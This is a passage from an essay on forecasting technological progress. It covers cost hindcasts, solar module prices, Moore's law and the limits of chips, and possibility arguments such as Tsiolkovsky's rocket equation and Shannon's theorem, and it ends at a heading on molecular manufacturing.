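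For 2026 the central forecast is $0.22 in 2013 dollars. US prices in general have risen by roughly 40 percent since 2013, so this is about $0.31 in today's money, with a one-standard-deviation range of $0.13 to $0.74. Actual prices depend heavily on where the buyer is:

- Chinese modules for export cost $0.106 per watt in November, according to pv magazine's *China's TOPCon solar module export prices slip as makers clear low-efficiency stock* (2026). (TOPCon is a common type of silicon cell.)
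- In Europe, the cheapest type averaged $0.128 in September, according to PV Tech's *European PV module prices inch downwards in September* (2026).
- The American median was $0.28 in the first quarter. pv magazine's *US solar module prices face upward pressure* (2026) attributes the high price to anti-dumping duties and rules against foreign suppliers.

The American price is close to the central forecast, while the Chinese one is about 1.3 standard deviations below it, a level the trend would not have reached until about 2037. Neither would be surprising under the model. But the American price is 2.6 times the Chinese one for broadly the same technology, so the forecast was either nearly right or a decade too slow, depending on which market counts as the outcome. The historical record in Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) is also a mixture of three sources, and its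 prices from 2010 onwards are for modules sold in Europe.

Prices can also change without any change in the technology. pv magazine's *China TOPCon solar module prices climb over 30% since mid-December* (2026) reports that the increase followed the removal of export rebates and a rise in cell prices, in an industry with far more capacity than it needed. In about five weeks, the increase reversed more than two and a half years of price declines at the trend rate.

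Farmer and Lafond also extrapolated the growth of solar production, but this forecast was much less accurate. On their trend line, solar would supply 20 percent of the world's energy by 2027, but in 2026 its share is still far below that. They had warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from its exponential trend, and they gave no error estimate for the production forecast.

### Which technologies the tests include

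Forecasters should be cautious about using these results to predict when a new technology will arrive, because the sample favours success. Farmer and Lafond chose cost series mainly because they were available, and a technology that never worked has none. The hindcasts therefore show how well a trend predicts the price of an existing product, but not how often an unproven machine, such as a fusion reactor, keeps improving on trend until it becomes useful.

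The requirement that costs had fallen significantly introduces a second bias, because a forecaster in the middle of a series could not have known whether it would meet that requirement. If a cost fell for decades and then rose again, the series could be excluded, along with the bad forecasts made just before the reversal. For example, construction costs for coal-fired power plants, which were not among the 66 series, fell until about 1980 and then rose.

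Nuclear electricity was among the 13 series that Farmer and Lafond dropped, along with crude oil, petrol, maize and refined sugar. Its cost drifted upward by 0.13 a year. Leaving it out makes progress look more universal than it was, but the omission doesn't show that extrapolation would have failed. Someone who extended the rising trend would have forecast further increases, whereas expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades.

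Long series also have a disproportionate influence. The American milk price series covers 79 years and, judging by the lengths of the series, accounts for 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts. Only nine series are long enough to give any forecasts 20 years ahead, and milk accounts for 54 of those 121 forecasts. Much of the chemical data comes from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so many of the shorter-range forecasts are about bulk chemicals before that year.

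To check whether the mix of technologies affected their results, Farmer and Lafond gave every technology equal weight and, separately, removed half of them at random. Neither change made much difference. They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. At longer horizons progress was slightly slower than forecast, but it is hard to know how reliable this finding is, because far fewer technologies had records long enough to test and reweighting cannot make up for the missing ones.

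The data also have faults that probably make forecasting look harder than it is. Television sets improved greatly while their prices fell, so the price of a television understates the progress. Some series record prices and others production costs. Farmer and Lafond expected cleaner data to give better forecasts.

### Does the choice of formula matter?

The choice of formula seems to matter much less than the choice of technology. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared six formulas on 62 technologies with records of 10 to 39 years. Four of the formulas were Moore's law, Wright's law, Wright's law with a one-year lag, and a formula by Goddard in which cost depends on annual production, so that progress comes only from economies of scale. The fifth combined Wright's law with Goddard's formula, and the sixth combined Wright's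 law with Moore's law.

Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, and Moore's law was almost as accurate. Goddard's formula did worse over short periods, which suggests that accumulated experience matters as well as the current scale of production. But accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

A model combining Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. Its extra parameter had fitted chance variation in the past data. For the same reason, a close fit to past data is poor evidence that a more complicated curve will predict a date more accurately.

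Production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every series, and Moore's law and Wright's law coincide under exponential growth. The tests therefore can't show whether buying more of a technology makes it cheaper sooner. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. That advantage was clearest at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare.

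In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Way, Ives and colleagues applied methods of this kind to solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. They point out that most models of the energy economy had overestimated the cost of renewables and underestimated how quickly people would install them. Their own methods had passed hindcasts on more than 50 technologies. Their cost forecasts, however, depend on how much of each technology people deploy. To predict when a technology will reach a given cost, a forecaster therefore also has to predict deployment, and Farmer and Lafond's solar extrapolation shows that such predictions can be badly wrong.

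More recent work on electrolysers points to another source of error, which is the assumption about whose experience lowers whose costs. *The structure of technological learning* keeps the learning rate fixed and varies this assumption, for example whether production in one region lowers costs at a factory in another. Reasonable assumptions gave materially different cost projections. This matters most for young technologies, whose records are too short to show which assumption is right.

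Much of the favourable evidence comes from overlapping research teams. Farmer co-wrote Nagy's and Way's studies as well as his own with Lafond, and Way co-wrote Meng and colleagues' comparison with experts. Farmer and Lafond also took most of their data series from the database that Nagy and others had built, so the agreement between those two studies is not an independent replication.

### Models against experts

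In Meng and colleagues' study of six energy technologies, versions of Moore's and Wright's laws forecast progress better than experts did, but both underestimated it. This seems to conflict with Farmer and Lafond's long hindcasts, in which progress was slower than forecast. The likeliest explanation is the choice of period and industry. Meng and colleagues suggest that policies, along with social and market forces, changed the whole energy sector. Such a change would make several technologies beat their trends together, so six such successes are closer to one observation than to six. Professor Anadon, who co-wrote the study, makes a similar point in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, cautioning that the analysis covers one period and correlated technologies. It would be unwise to correct every forecast for pessimism on this evidence.

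The experts' ranges are a clearer problem. Meng and colleagues found that experts generally gave narrower ranges for 2030 costs than the models did. Farmer and Lafond's work shows how wide a range may need to be to reflect the uncertainty, and so does an earlier forecast in which Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009. They put the cost of electricity from home solar systems in 2030 at 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, with a range from 0.4 to 11 cents. A range that wide is of little use to someone planning a power station, but the data didn't support a narrower one.

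Experts may do better when asked about the technology itself. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method, published by Sievert and colleagues in 2024, in which experts say how complex a technology's components are and how much each installation has to be customised. The method then uses the cost records of similar technologies to turn the answers into a likely learning rate. When Sievert and colleagues checked it against solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped 83 to 100 percent with actual costs. They tested only three technologies, and wide ranges overlap easily. Still, the experts can answer from engineering knowledge and don't have to estimate the learning rate themselves.

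Other tests have covered single technologies. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a test in which Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to processor transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. All the values from 2014 to 2018 fell inside the predicted range. But four years is a short test after 44 years of data, and predicting when a new technology will arrive usually requires extrapolating much further ahead.

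### The record of published predictions

Studies of the accuracy of published predictions are harder to compare than hindcasts. A hindcast applies a fixed rule to every series in a database, while people who publish predictions choose their own subjects and methods.

The most encouraging result comes from military technology. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Kott and Perconti, assessed forecasts that several authors had made in the 1990s about the year 2020, and judged their accuracy "respectably high". This is evidence that people can forecast technology decades ahead, but because the judgment covers the forecasters as a group, it doesn't show whether their accuracy came from extrapolating trends or from engineering knowledge.

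*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examined *MIT Technology Review*'s predictions of breakthrough technologies and found that the magazine did poorly. It suggests that the magazine probably paid too much attention to new science. It recommends watching technologies that are improving quickly, such as electronic components, and asking what they will make affordable. This supports extrapolating trends, but the recommended approach had not been tested in the same way as the magazine's predictions.

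The programmer Dan Luu reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a 2022 review of futurists. He took his main group from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and checked the predictions that were specific enough and old enough to score. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who relied heavily on exponential trends, had claimed 86 percent accuracy. Luu checked a list of predictions that a supporter had cited for this figure and found an accuracy of 7 percent. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 percent and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10 percent.

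The people who did better mostly knew their subject in detail. Steve Yegge, a software engineer who drew on what he had seen at Amazon and Google, scored 50 percent. Luu also credits the early leaders of Microsoft with an accurate general picture, although their predictions were too vague about dates to score. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 percent, but mainly by making conservative predictions and betting against people who had made rash ones.

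Luu acknowledges that he chose the successful predictors from memory, having found none on the Wikipedia list. Experts whose predictions failed are less likely to come to mind, so his comparison can't show how often deep knowledge leads to good forecasts. Holden Karnofsky judged a similar record more generously. On his blog Cold Takes, he reviewed old predictions by science fiction writers, including Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, and concluded that the writers were fallible but not guessing blindly. He concedes that no clear numerical benchmark separates a fine record from a bad one.

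Luu's evidence against Kurzweil is compatible with Farmer and Lafond's results, because Kurzweil often did not extend the measured trend. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would be adding more than a year. The actual gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Luu points out that a plot of life expectancy since 1950 is close to a straight line that gradually flattens. Extending that line would have given a much more accurate prediction.

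Kurzweil also forecast that computing would improve at an accelerating exponential rate. Luu, who was following the industry at the time, recalls that chip engineers widely expected the recent rapid gains in speed to be temporary, and that undergraduate courses taught the reasons. The recent data were misleading in this case, and someone who understood what was driving the gains could have known that.

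Futurists' predictions and cost hindcasts are also scored differently. A prediction that a device will be in common use by 2009 depends on its cost, performance, competition and demand, and it is marked wrong if that happens in 2012 instead. A hindcast of one product's cost avoids most of these conditions, and a near miss counts as a small error. A bare prediction that solar modules would fall below $0.30 in 2023 could fail by the standard Luu applied to futurists if it were two years off in either direction, but by Farmer and Lafond's standard it would be an unusually good forecast.

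## Why do some trends last for decades, and what ends them?

Farmer and Lafond's model assumes that a technology will keep improving at its past average rate, but includes no explanation of why it should. The philosopher Karl Popper thought forecasters need such an explanation. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he distinguished laws of nature, which hold everywhere and at all times, from trends, which are facts about one stretch of history and continue only while the conditions behind them last. His example was the accumulation of machinery and other means of production, which he did not expect to continue in a rapidly shrinking population.

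Jordan explains in *Philosophy and Ideology* (1963) that a scientific prediction combines universal laws with initial conditions. An astronomer can predict an eclipse from the law of gravitation and the present positions and speeds of the Sun, Earth and Moon. Someone who extends a cost curve has no such law, and usually only a vague idea of the conditions. Jordan adds that even a forecaster who knows some of the conditions can never be certain of knowing them all.

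He is right, but the point is less damaging than it sounds. Farmer and Lafond listed no conditions, yet their forecast errors were about as large as their model implied. Anyone who trusts a trend is still assuming that its conditions will hold, whether or not they know what those conditions are. A forecaster who knows some of them can check whether they still hold, and may notice a problem before the trend changes.

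### Many small improvements

One possible reason for steady progress is that a technology has many parts, and people keep finding slightly better versions of them. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues modelled this idea in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009). In their model, an inventor picks a component at random and tries a new version of it. This gives new random costs to that component and to those that depend on it, d components in all. The inventor keeps the change only if it lowers their combined cost.

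With a single component, the inventor draws random numbers between 0 and 1 and keeps the lowest. If the current cost is c, a new draw beats it with probability c, so the next improvement takes longer to find, on average, as the component gets cheaper. A draw that beats c lands on average at c/2, which makes the average saving per attempt c²/2. After t attempts the expected cost is 1/(1 + t).

Progress is slower when components interact, because several new costs have to come out well together. In the long run the cost is then proportional to

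t^(−1/(γd))

where γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of one component. This is Wright's law with attempts in place of cumulative production. If γd is 3, each doubling of attempts multiplies the cost by 0.79, close to the commonly reported progress ratio of 0.8. If γd is 6, the ratio is 0.89. The total number of components makes no difference to the long-run rate.

The model could also explain why some cost curves are smooth and others jagged. A component can get cheaper when the inventor works on it directly, or as a side effect of work on another component, and the easiest of these routes determines how fast its cost falls. The component that improves most slowly, even by its easiest route, eventually dominates the total cost. If several components are equally slow to improve, their chance improvements come at different times and average out, so the total falls steadily.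 If there is only one, the total barely moves for long periods and then drops sharply. A long flat stretch in such a technology is therefore weak evidence that progress has ended.

McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that real inventors use science and past experience and redesign whole products, while the model's inventor guesses at random within a fixed design. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* similarly criticizes this family of models for leaving out the exchange between science and technology. McNerney and colleagues proposed a test comparing engineers' charts of how components depend on each other with measured rates of progress, but they did not carry it out. Since γ is hard to measure separately, the match with 0.8 is only weak evidence for the model. Because the model lets costs fall to zero, it can explain why a trend persists but not why one would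 stop.

### Rising research effort

If each doubling of attempts cuts the cost by the same percentage, a steady fall in cost requires exponentially more attempts. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) found this pattern in computer chips. The paper estimated the number of researchers by dividing semiconductor firms' research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers. Between 1971 and 2014, that number rose 18-fold, or about 6.8 percent a year, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. Each researcher in 2014 was therefore contributing about one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate as in 1971.

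The figure of 18 depends on which spending is counted, and other industry-wide measures range from 8 to 26. Bloom and colleagues also assumed that chips improved at a constant rate. If progress had slowed by 2014, output per researcher fell even further than they estimated. They found a similar decline in farming. American yields of maize, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, while research on them grew between 3-fold and more than 25-fold from 1969, depending on the crop and the measure. According to the blog Nintil, a follow-up study extended the finding beyond the United States.

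So the steady exponential growth described by Moore's law has depended on exponential growth in research effort. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity may have fallen so fast because so much research used up the easier ideas. If that is right and research effort stopped growing now, their figures imply that a chip with 32 times as many transistors would arrive after about 14 years, compared with 10 on the old trend. But after five years the count would be only about a fifth below trend, which a forecaster could easily mistake for noise. Data on research spending would have shown the problem much earlier.

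### When the forecast is a target

Forecasts can also affect what they predict. Hetman notes in *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a 1977 report for a NATO advisory group, that people make forecasts to act on them, and their actions may make the forecasts self-fulfilling or self-defeating. Bloom and colleagues mention that research programmes often treat the doubling of transistor density as a goal.

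From the 1990s, the semiconductor industry wrote this goal into shared roadmaps, which set out what each generation of chips would require and when. A new generation depends on lithography machines, chemicals, design software and factories from many firms, and a firm gains little by being ready years before the rest. With a common schedule, each firm could invest expecting the others to be ready too.

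A trend is steadier when firms work to meet its forecasts, provided that the target is reachable and they can afford it. This also affects how strongly the past record supports a new forecast, because decades of accurate forecasts partly reflect those efforts, which can stop. The semiconductor industry discontinued its international roadmap in 2016, by which time only a handful of firms could still afford to compete at the leading edge.

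### One method after another

A trend may also outlast the method that started it. Each technology levels off, but the next one takes over and the overall curve keeps rising. Forecasters call this curve an envelope, which MarketingProfs' *Envelope S-Curves* defines as the curve touching the S-curves of successive technologies that provide the same benefit. The technologies may arrive in a certain order because later ones depend on earlier ones. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* describes a simulation by Arthur and Polak in which complex logic circuits could evolve only after circuits of intermediate complexity had appeared.

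Atlantic crossing times show how far to trust such a curve. *Ruthless Extrapolation*, a post on the physicist's blog Do the Math, puts the improvement at 1.2 percent a year over a few hundred years of sailing ships and steamers. Extending that rate to 2012, the year of the calculation, gives a crossing of 37 hours. No ship could cross that fast, but airliners had been crossing in far less time for decades. Once aircraft entered the record, the rate of improvement rose to 5.7 percent a year.

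Someone who believed in the envelope would have been right to expect something faster than steamers, but would have had the wrong rate. They would also have had to guess the date, because the ship data contain nothing about when somebody would build a working aeroplane. *Toward green mobility*, by Ausubel, Marchetti and Meyer, emphasises how slowly new methods of transport spread, so the best available speed can jump long before most travellers benefit. An envelope deserves more trust when the next method already exists and only needs improving.

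### Moore's law and the limits of chips

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and he expected this to continue for a decade. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years. For most of the time since, engineers with good physical arguments have predicted the end of the trend.

One argument was about light. Chipmakers print circuits by projecting a pattern onto silicon, and the narrowest line they can print is roughly

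k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens handles, and k depends on the printing process. With reasonable values for early machines (a wavelength of 436 nanometres, an aperture of 0.3 and a k of 0.8), the formula gives 1.2 micrometres, or 1,200 nanometres. Many engineers expected optical printing to fail at around one micrometre.

But manufacturers changed every number in the formula. They moved to 193-nanometre laser light and put water between the lens and the silicon, which raised the aperture to 1.35. They also brought k close to 0.25, the minimum for printing evenly spaced lines in one exposure. With these values, the formula gives 36 nanometres. To print smaller features, they exposed each layer several times, and then adopted extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.

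Another limit was on the thickness of the insulating layer under a transistor's gate, the electrode that switches the current. For decades this layer was made of silicon dioxide. By the early 2000s it was little more than a nanometre thick, only a few atoms, and electrons were tunnelling through it. Making it much thinner would have caused unacceptable leakage, so the limit was real for silicon dioxide. In 2007 Intel switched to an insulator containing hafnium, which can be thicker and still give the gate the same control over the current.

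The limit that did end a trend was about heat. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had shown in 1974 why smaller transistors were so advantageous. The heat from a working transistor is roughly proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × switching frequency

If a designer shrinks every dimension of a transistor by a factor of 1.4 and lowers the voltage by the same factor, the capacitance also falls by that factor and the transistor can switch 1.4 times as fast. Each transistor then gives off half as much heat, and twice as many fit into the same area, so the chip runs faster without getting hotter. Engineers call this Dennard scaling.

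Dennard scaling depends on lowering the supply voltage each time transistors shrink. A transistor turns on at a threshold voltage, and designers have to lower that threshold too to keep the transistor fast at a lower supply voltage. But at room temperature, every 60 millivolts off the threshold lets about ten times as much current leak through when the transistor is off, so lowering it by 180 millivolts multiplies the leakage by about a thousand. By the mid-2000s designers could not tolerate much more leakage, and voltages stopped falling in step with size. With the voltage fixed, the usual shrink and gain in speed from one generation to the next double the heat from each square millimetre.

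Intel's fastest processors went from 100 megahertz in 1994 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004. At that rate they would have passed 100 gigahertz by 2014, but two decades after 2004 the fastest desktop chips reach only about 6 gigahertz. According to Luu, chip engineers had expected this slowdown.

Transistor counts kept rising because manufacturers could still make transistors smaller, and they used the extra ones to put several processor cores on a chip. Do the Math cited the move to multiple cores as a sign that physical limits were bringing Moore's law to a stop. A reader objected that Moore's law describes the number of transistors, so adding cores is consistent with it. The reader was right about the definition, but rising transistor counts would have been little help to a forecaster who needed single processors to get faster.

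Density growth has slowed since. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, began volume production of its 2-nanometre process in late 2025, about two years after an improved version of its 3-nanometre process. (These names no longer correspond to the size of any part of the transistor.) According to TSMC, a typical mixed design is about 15 percent denser on the newer process, compared with the 100 percent increase that Moore's law would require.

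The trend in transistors per package has held up much better. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and doubling every two years from there gives about 220 billion for 2024. Nvidia's B200, an AI processor announced that year, has 208 billion. But Nvidia reached that number by joining two chips, each close to the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once. Going into 2026, the number of transistors per package was still roughly on the schedule set by Moore's law, but the number per square millimetre was well behind.

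The arguments about light and silicon dioxide were correct for a particular wavelength and a particular material, but wrong when people applied them to chips in general. The 60-millivolt figure comes from the temperature and the electron's charge. It applies to any transistor that works by letting electrons with enough thermal energy over a barrier, whatever its size or material, and the industry had no other kind that it could mass-produce. But the figure falls if the chip is colder, and researchers have built transistors that switch more sharply because electrons tunnel through the barrier. The 60-millivolt figure limited voltage and speed, so an engineer who used it to predict that transistor counts would stop rising in 2005 would also have been wrong.

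### Exhausted returns

A trend can also fade because people have used up the best opportunities. Mining is the simplest case. Do the Math describes the Kennecott copper mines in Alaska, where some of the ore was 70 percent copper. The ore that companies mine today is usually less than 1 percent copper. Large-scale production began in 1911, peaked in 1916, and ended for good in 1938 because the deposit was gone. A curve fitted to the first five years would have accurately described how quickly the company could dig, but not how much copper there was.

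Ideas can become too expensive to find, though they do not run out in quite this way. At the rate Bloom and colleagues measured, keeping chips on trend for another 43 years would mean multiplying the number of researchers by 18 again, to more than 300 times the 1971 number. No law of physics forbids that, but at some point another doubling will cost more than customers will pay.

### When nobody will pay

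The speed of passenger aircraft stopped rising before it reached a physical limit. The best airliner time across the Atlantic stopped improving at a little over three hours with Concorde, the supersonic airliner that entered service in 1976. It got worse after airlines retired Concorde in 2003 because it was too expensive to operate. Do the Math extends the aircraft-era trend to a 19-minute crossing in 2012, a two-minute crossing in 2050, and travel faster than light by 2200.

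For decades before that, faster aircraft had also been cheaper to run per passenger, so airlines had a reason to keep buying them even if they did not value speed for its own sake. Rosenberg and Thompson's *Technological Change and Productivity Growth in the Air Transport Industry* measures an aircraft's productivity as its speed multiplied by its passenger capacity. Productivity rose enough that the direct operating cost per passenger-mile fell with each successive aircraft. According to a 1960s issue of the industry's *Aerospace* magazine, jets flew about five times faster than the best transports of the late 1920s, and the operating cost had dropped from more than 30 cents per seat-mile in the 1920s to about 3.7 cents.

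At supersonic speeds the two goals conflicted. Ingenia's *What Price Speed* points out that higher speeds need more installed power, whether on land, at sea or in the air. Concorde's lift-to-drag ratio at cruising speed was about 7, compared with roughly 18 for a large subsonic jet, so it needed about two and a half times as much thrust for each tonne of weight. An engineer could have calculated this in advance and had a reason to doubt that the speed curve would continue, even though supersonic flight was clearly possible.

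Trends that end for lack of money can start again. Do the Math observes that hardly anyone in 1962 would have predicted that fifty years later the United States would be unable to launch people even into low orbit. The country regained that ability in 2020. The long pause in tokamak records, while fusion researchers concentrated on ITER, may turn out to be of this kind too.

### Checks before extending a curve

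Internet commerce grew rapidly in the 1990s and then shrank when the expected profits did not appear. Technology Futures, a forecasting consultancy, uses this example to show that a trend can reverse when the forces behind it change. A forecaster can look for such changes before extrapolating a trend. The battery airliner is a useful case for this, since it becomes possible in 2034 if the trend in energy density continues.

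1. Make sure that the curve measures what the project needs. Transistor counts and clock speeds rose together for decades and then separated. For the airliner, that means following charging speed and battery life as well as energy per kilogram.

2. Work out how large the inputs would have to be by the crossing date. If battery research behaves like chip research, keeping up the present rate for 12 years would take a little over twice as many researchers. That seems affordable. The same calculation for a date 60 years away gives more than 50 times as many.

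3. Look for a physical limit between today's value and the threshold, and find out which methods it covers. Viswanathan's projected ceiling rules out the airliner only for lithium-ion, so the forecaster should ask whether another chemistry already works in a laboratory and how quickly it is improving.

4. Find out who is paying for the improvement and what they want from it. Most of the money in batteries comes from cars, and many carmakers have switched to lithium iron phosphate cells, which are cheaper but store less energy per kilogram. If car buyers care more about price than weight, the aircraft industry may have to pay for lighter batteries itself, and its market is much smaller.

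## What can known principles show to be possible?

When a trend runs into a ceiling, past data seldom show whether another method could get past it. Known principles sometimes do. A possibility argument usually goes like this:

1. Here is a design.
2. Well-tested models imply that it works.
3. The design's margins are larger than the models' errors.
4. So at least one workable design exists.

The designer doesn't need exact answers. Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, an updated edition of his 1986 book, gives the example of a suspension bridge. An engineer doesn't have to know the exact stress in a cable, or the exact stress that would break it, as long as the first is certainly below the second. Such a conclusion can still hold after the theory behind it has been replaced. Engineers still plan spaceflights with Newton's theory of gravity because Einstein's corrections are too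 small to matter.

### Where the argument can fail

The design may be incomplete. If the designer specifies a part only by what it is supposed to do, the conclusion depends on somebody finding a way to build that part, just as NASA's airliner depends on a future battery cell.

The models may be wrong for the conditions the design would face. Drexler compares Leonardo da Vinci's designs for machines with those for aircraft. Leonardo understood levers and geometry, and his ball bearings worked about three hundred years later, once people could make parts hard and precise enough. His flying machines could never have worked as he described them, because there was not yet a science of aerodynamics for calculating the forces on a wing. One way to tell the two cases apart in advance is to ask whether people have already built things that depend on the same models, and whether those things behaved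 as calculated.

Margins can also be smaller than they appear. If a design must meet 100 independent requirements, and the engineer is 99 percent sure of each, the chance that it meets all of them is 37 percent. At 99.9 percent each, the chance is 90 percent. Some results also depend exponentially on an input, so a small error in the input can use up a large margin.

### Tsiolkovsky's rocket

A rocket accelerates by throwing mass backwards. If it expels a small mass dm at an exhaust speed u, conservation of momentum gives the remaining mass m an extra speed of u × dm/m. Adding up these gains as the mass falls from m₀ to m₁ gives

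change in speed = u × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published this equation in 1903. A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7.8 kilometres per second. Gravity and air resistance during the climb raise the total the rocket must supply to about 9.4 kilometres per second. With an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres per second, roughly what kerosene and liquid oxygen provide, the mass ratio m₀/m₁ has to be e^(9.4/3), or about 23. Propellant then makes up 96 percent of the rocket's mass at launch, and the other 4 percent has to include the tanks, engines and payload.

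If tanks and engines make up a tenth of a fuelled rocket's mass, its mass ratio is at most 10, even with no payload. That gives a speed of 6.9 kilometres per second, which is too slow to reach orbit. Staging solves this problem because the rocket drops empty tanks and engines on the way up and doesn't have to accelerate them any further. If each stage is one-tenth structure and supplies an equal share of the speed, a two-stage rocket can put 1.5 percent of its launch mass into orbit, and a three-stage rocket 2.2 percent.

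The mechanics in this argument was more than two centuries old. In a passage quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), Drexler adds that engineers in the early 20th century could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures reasonably well. The weakest input was the exhaust speed. A 10 percent drop, from 3 to 2.7 kilometres per second, raises the required mass ratio from 23 to 32. Tsiolkovsky assumed about 5.7 kilometres per second for hydrogen burning in oxygen, but real engines reach only about 4.5. The lower speed raises the required mass ratio from 5.2 to 8.1, which a staged rocket can still achieve, so his conclusion was still correct.

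By the end of the 1920s, Tsiolkovsky had published a study of multistage "rocket trains", and anyone who followed the calculation had good reason to think that chemical rockets could reach orbit. The first to do so launched Sputnik in 1957. The rocket equation did not show how to pump propellant fast enough, keep the flame from melting the engine, or steer. Development also needed funding, which the Soviet government provided because the rocket that launched Sputnik was designed to carry a nuclear warhead.

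Spaceflight is Drexler's favourite precedent, and he uses it as a model for molecular manufacturing in an opinion piece for the Oxford Martin School. It shows that an argument from known principles can be right decades before the technology exists. Because he picked a known success, the example doesn't show how often such arguments are right.

### Shannon's theorem and turbo codes

Some arguments show that a thing is possible without giving a design for it. In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, proved that good error-correcting codes exist, but he did not show how to build one.

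A noisy line might randomly flip 11 percent of the bits (ones and zeros) sent over it. The obvious remedy is to repeat each bit and let the receiver take a majority vote. Sending every bit three times reduces the error rate to 3.4 percent, and getting it below one in a million takes 25 repetitions. With this method, the closer the error rate gets to zero, the less information each transmitted bit carries.

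Shannon showed that this is false. Every noisy channel has a capacity, and at any rate below it some code makes errors as rare as the user likes. For a line that flips each bit with probability p, the capacity in message bits per transmitted bit is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With p = 0.11, this is almost exactly one half. Slightly more than two transmitted bits per message bit are therefore enough if the sender encodes the message in long blocks.

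The proof works by counting. In a block of n bits, the noise will flip close to 11 percent of them, which turns any given codeword into one of roughly 2^(n/2) likely strings. There are 2^n possible strings, so there is room for about 2^(n/2) codewords whose likely received versions don't overlap. Shannon supposed the sender picks the codewords at random. If there are noticeably fewer than 2^(n/2) of them, the chance of confusing one with another, averaged over all such random codes, shrinks towards zero as the blocks get longer. At least one code must be as good as the average, so a good code exists, although the proof doesn't identify it.

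The main difficulty was decoding rather than finding a good code, since nearly all long random codes are good. A random code with 1,000-bit blocks that works at 80 percent of this line's capacity has 2^400 codewords, or about 10^120, and the receiver would have to compare each received block with all of them.

In 1993 Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented turbo codes, which a receiver could decode in practice. The sender adds two sets of check bits to the message, calculating the second set after shuffling the message. The receiver has two decoders, one for each set. Each estimates how likely every bit is to be a one and passes its estimates to the other, which uses them to improve its own. Because of the shuffling, errors that are bunched together for one decoder are spread out for the other. After 18 rounds, with blocks of about 65,000 bits, one bit in 100,000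 was wrong, and the signal needed about 17 percent more energy per bit than Shannon's minimum. Without any code, it would have needed about nine times the minimum.

That took 45 years, but it could have happened sooner. By 1960, Robert Gallager had invented another family of codes that can also get very close to the limit. Computers of the time were too slow to make much use of them, and most of the field forgot about them until the 1990s.

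Shannon's conclusion was more certain than Tsiolkovsky's, because it could fail only if a real channel didn't behave like the one in the theorem. It gave engineers less help with building anything, but it did give them a target, since the theorem also proves that no code can beat capacity. An engineer in 1980 could calculate how much improvement was still possible, even without knowing how to achieve it.

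### Exploratory engineering

Drexler turned arguments like Tsiolkovsky's into a method called exploratory engineering. According to LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering*, a design made this way leads to an understanding of what future manufacturing could produce, rather than to a product as in ordinary engineering.

Drexler argues that this kind of foresight is possible even though nobody can predict scientific discoveries. Because scientists understood optics, they could predict the quality of the Voyager spacecraft's pictures of Saturn's rings when the cameras were still drawings, but not what the pictures would show. He also accepts that the details of a technology's development are unpredictable. In the mid-1950s, physicists could see that microcircuits were possible, but could not have foreseen the etching, masks and other processes that manufacturers would use. He compares technology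 to a race towards limits set by natural law, in which "the finish line is predictable" although the runners' path and pace are not.

The finish-line metaphor overstates what the method can show. A workable design establishes only a lower bound on what technology can achieve. Establishing a finish line, or upper bound, requires an argument that going further is impossible. Technology may also stop short of its physical limits. Edge's *Drexler's Law* records Drexler's claim that physical technology "evolves toward limits set by physical law", but passenger aircraft have become slower since Concorde without any physical limit forcing them to.

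Drexler applies the method mainly to molecular manufacturing. His 1992 technical book, *Nanosystems*, analyses machines that would build objects by pressing reactive molecules together at chosen sites. According to a review by Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, he proposed devices that would each carry out more than a million operations a second, and a system of them that would assemble a one-kilogram object in under three hours.

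One part of the argument concerns heat, which makes every part of a machine vibrate. If the arm that positions a molecule acts like a spring of stiffness k, the molecule strays from its place by a typical distance of

√(thermal energy / k)

At room temperature the thermal energy is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a molecule held with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre typically moves about 0.02 nanometres off target in any one direction. The distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond is about 0.15 nanometres. If a miss of 0.1 nanometres in one direction counts as an error, about one placement in a million fails. Doubling the stiffness reduces this to about four in a trillion, and halving it raises it to one in 2,000. This is a good example of exploratory engineering because the physics is well established and the designer can calculate how much stiffness would give a safe margin. But the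 calculation covers only the molecule's position, and the molecule could still react in the wrong way.

### The dispute over molecular manufacturing

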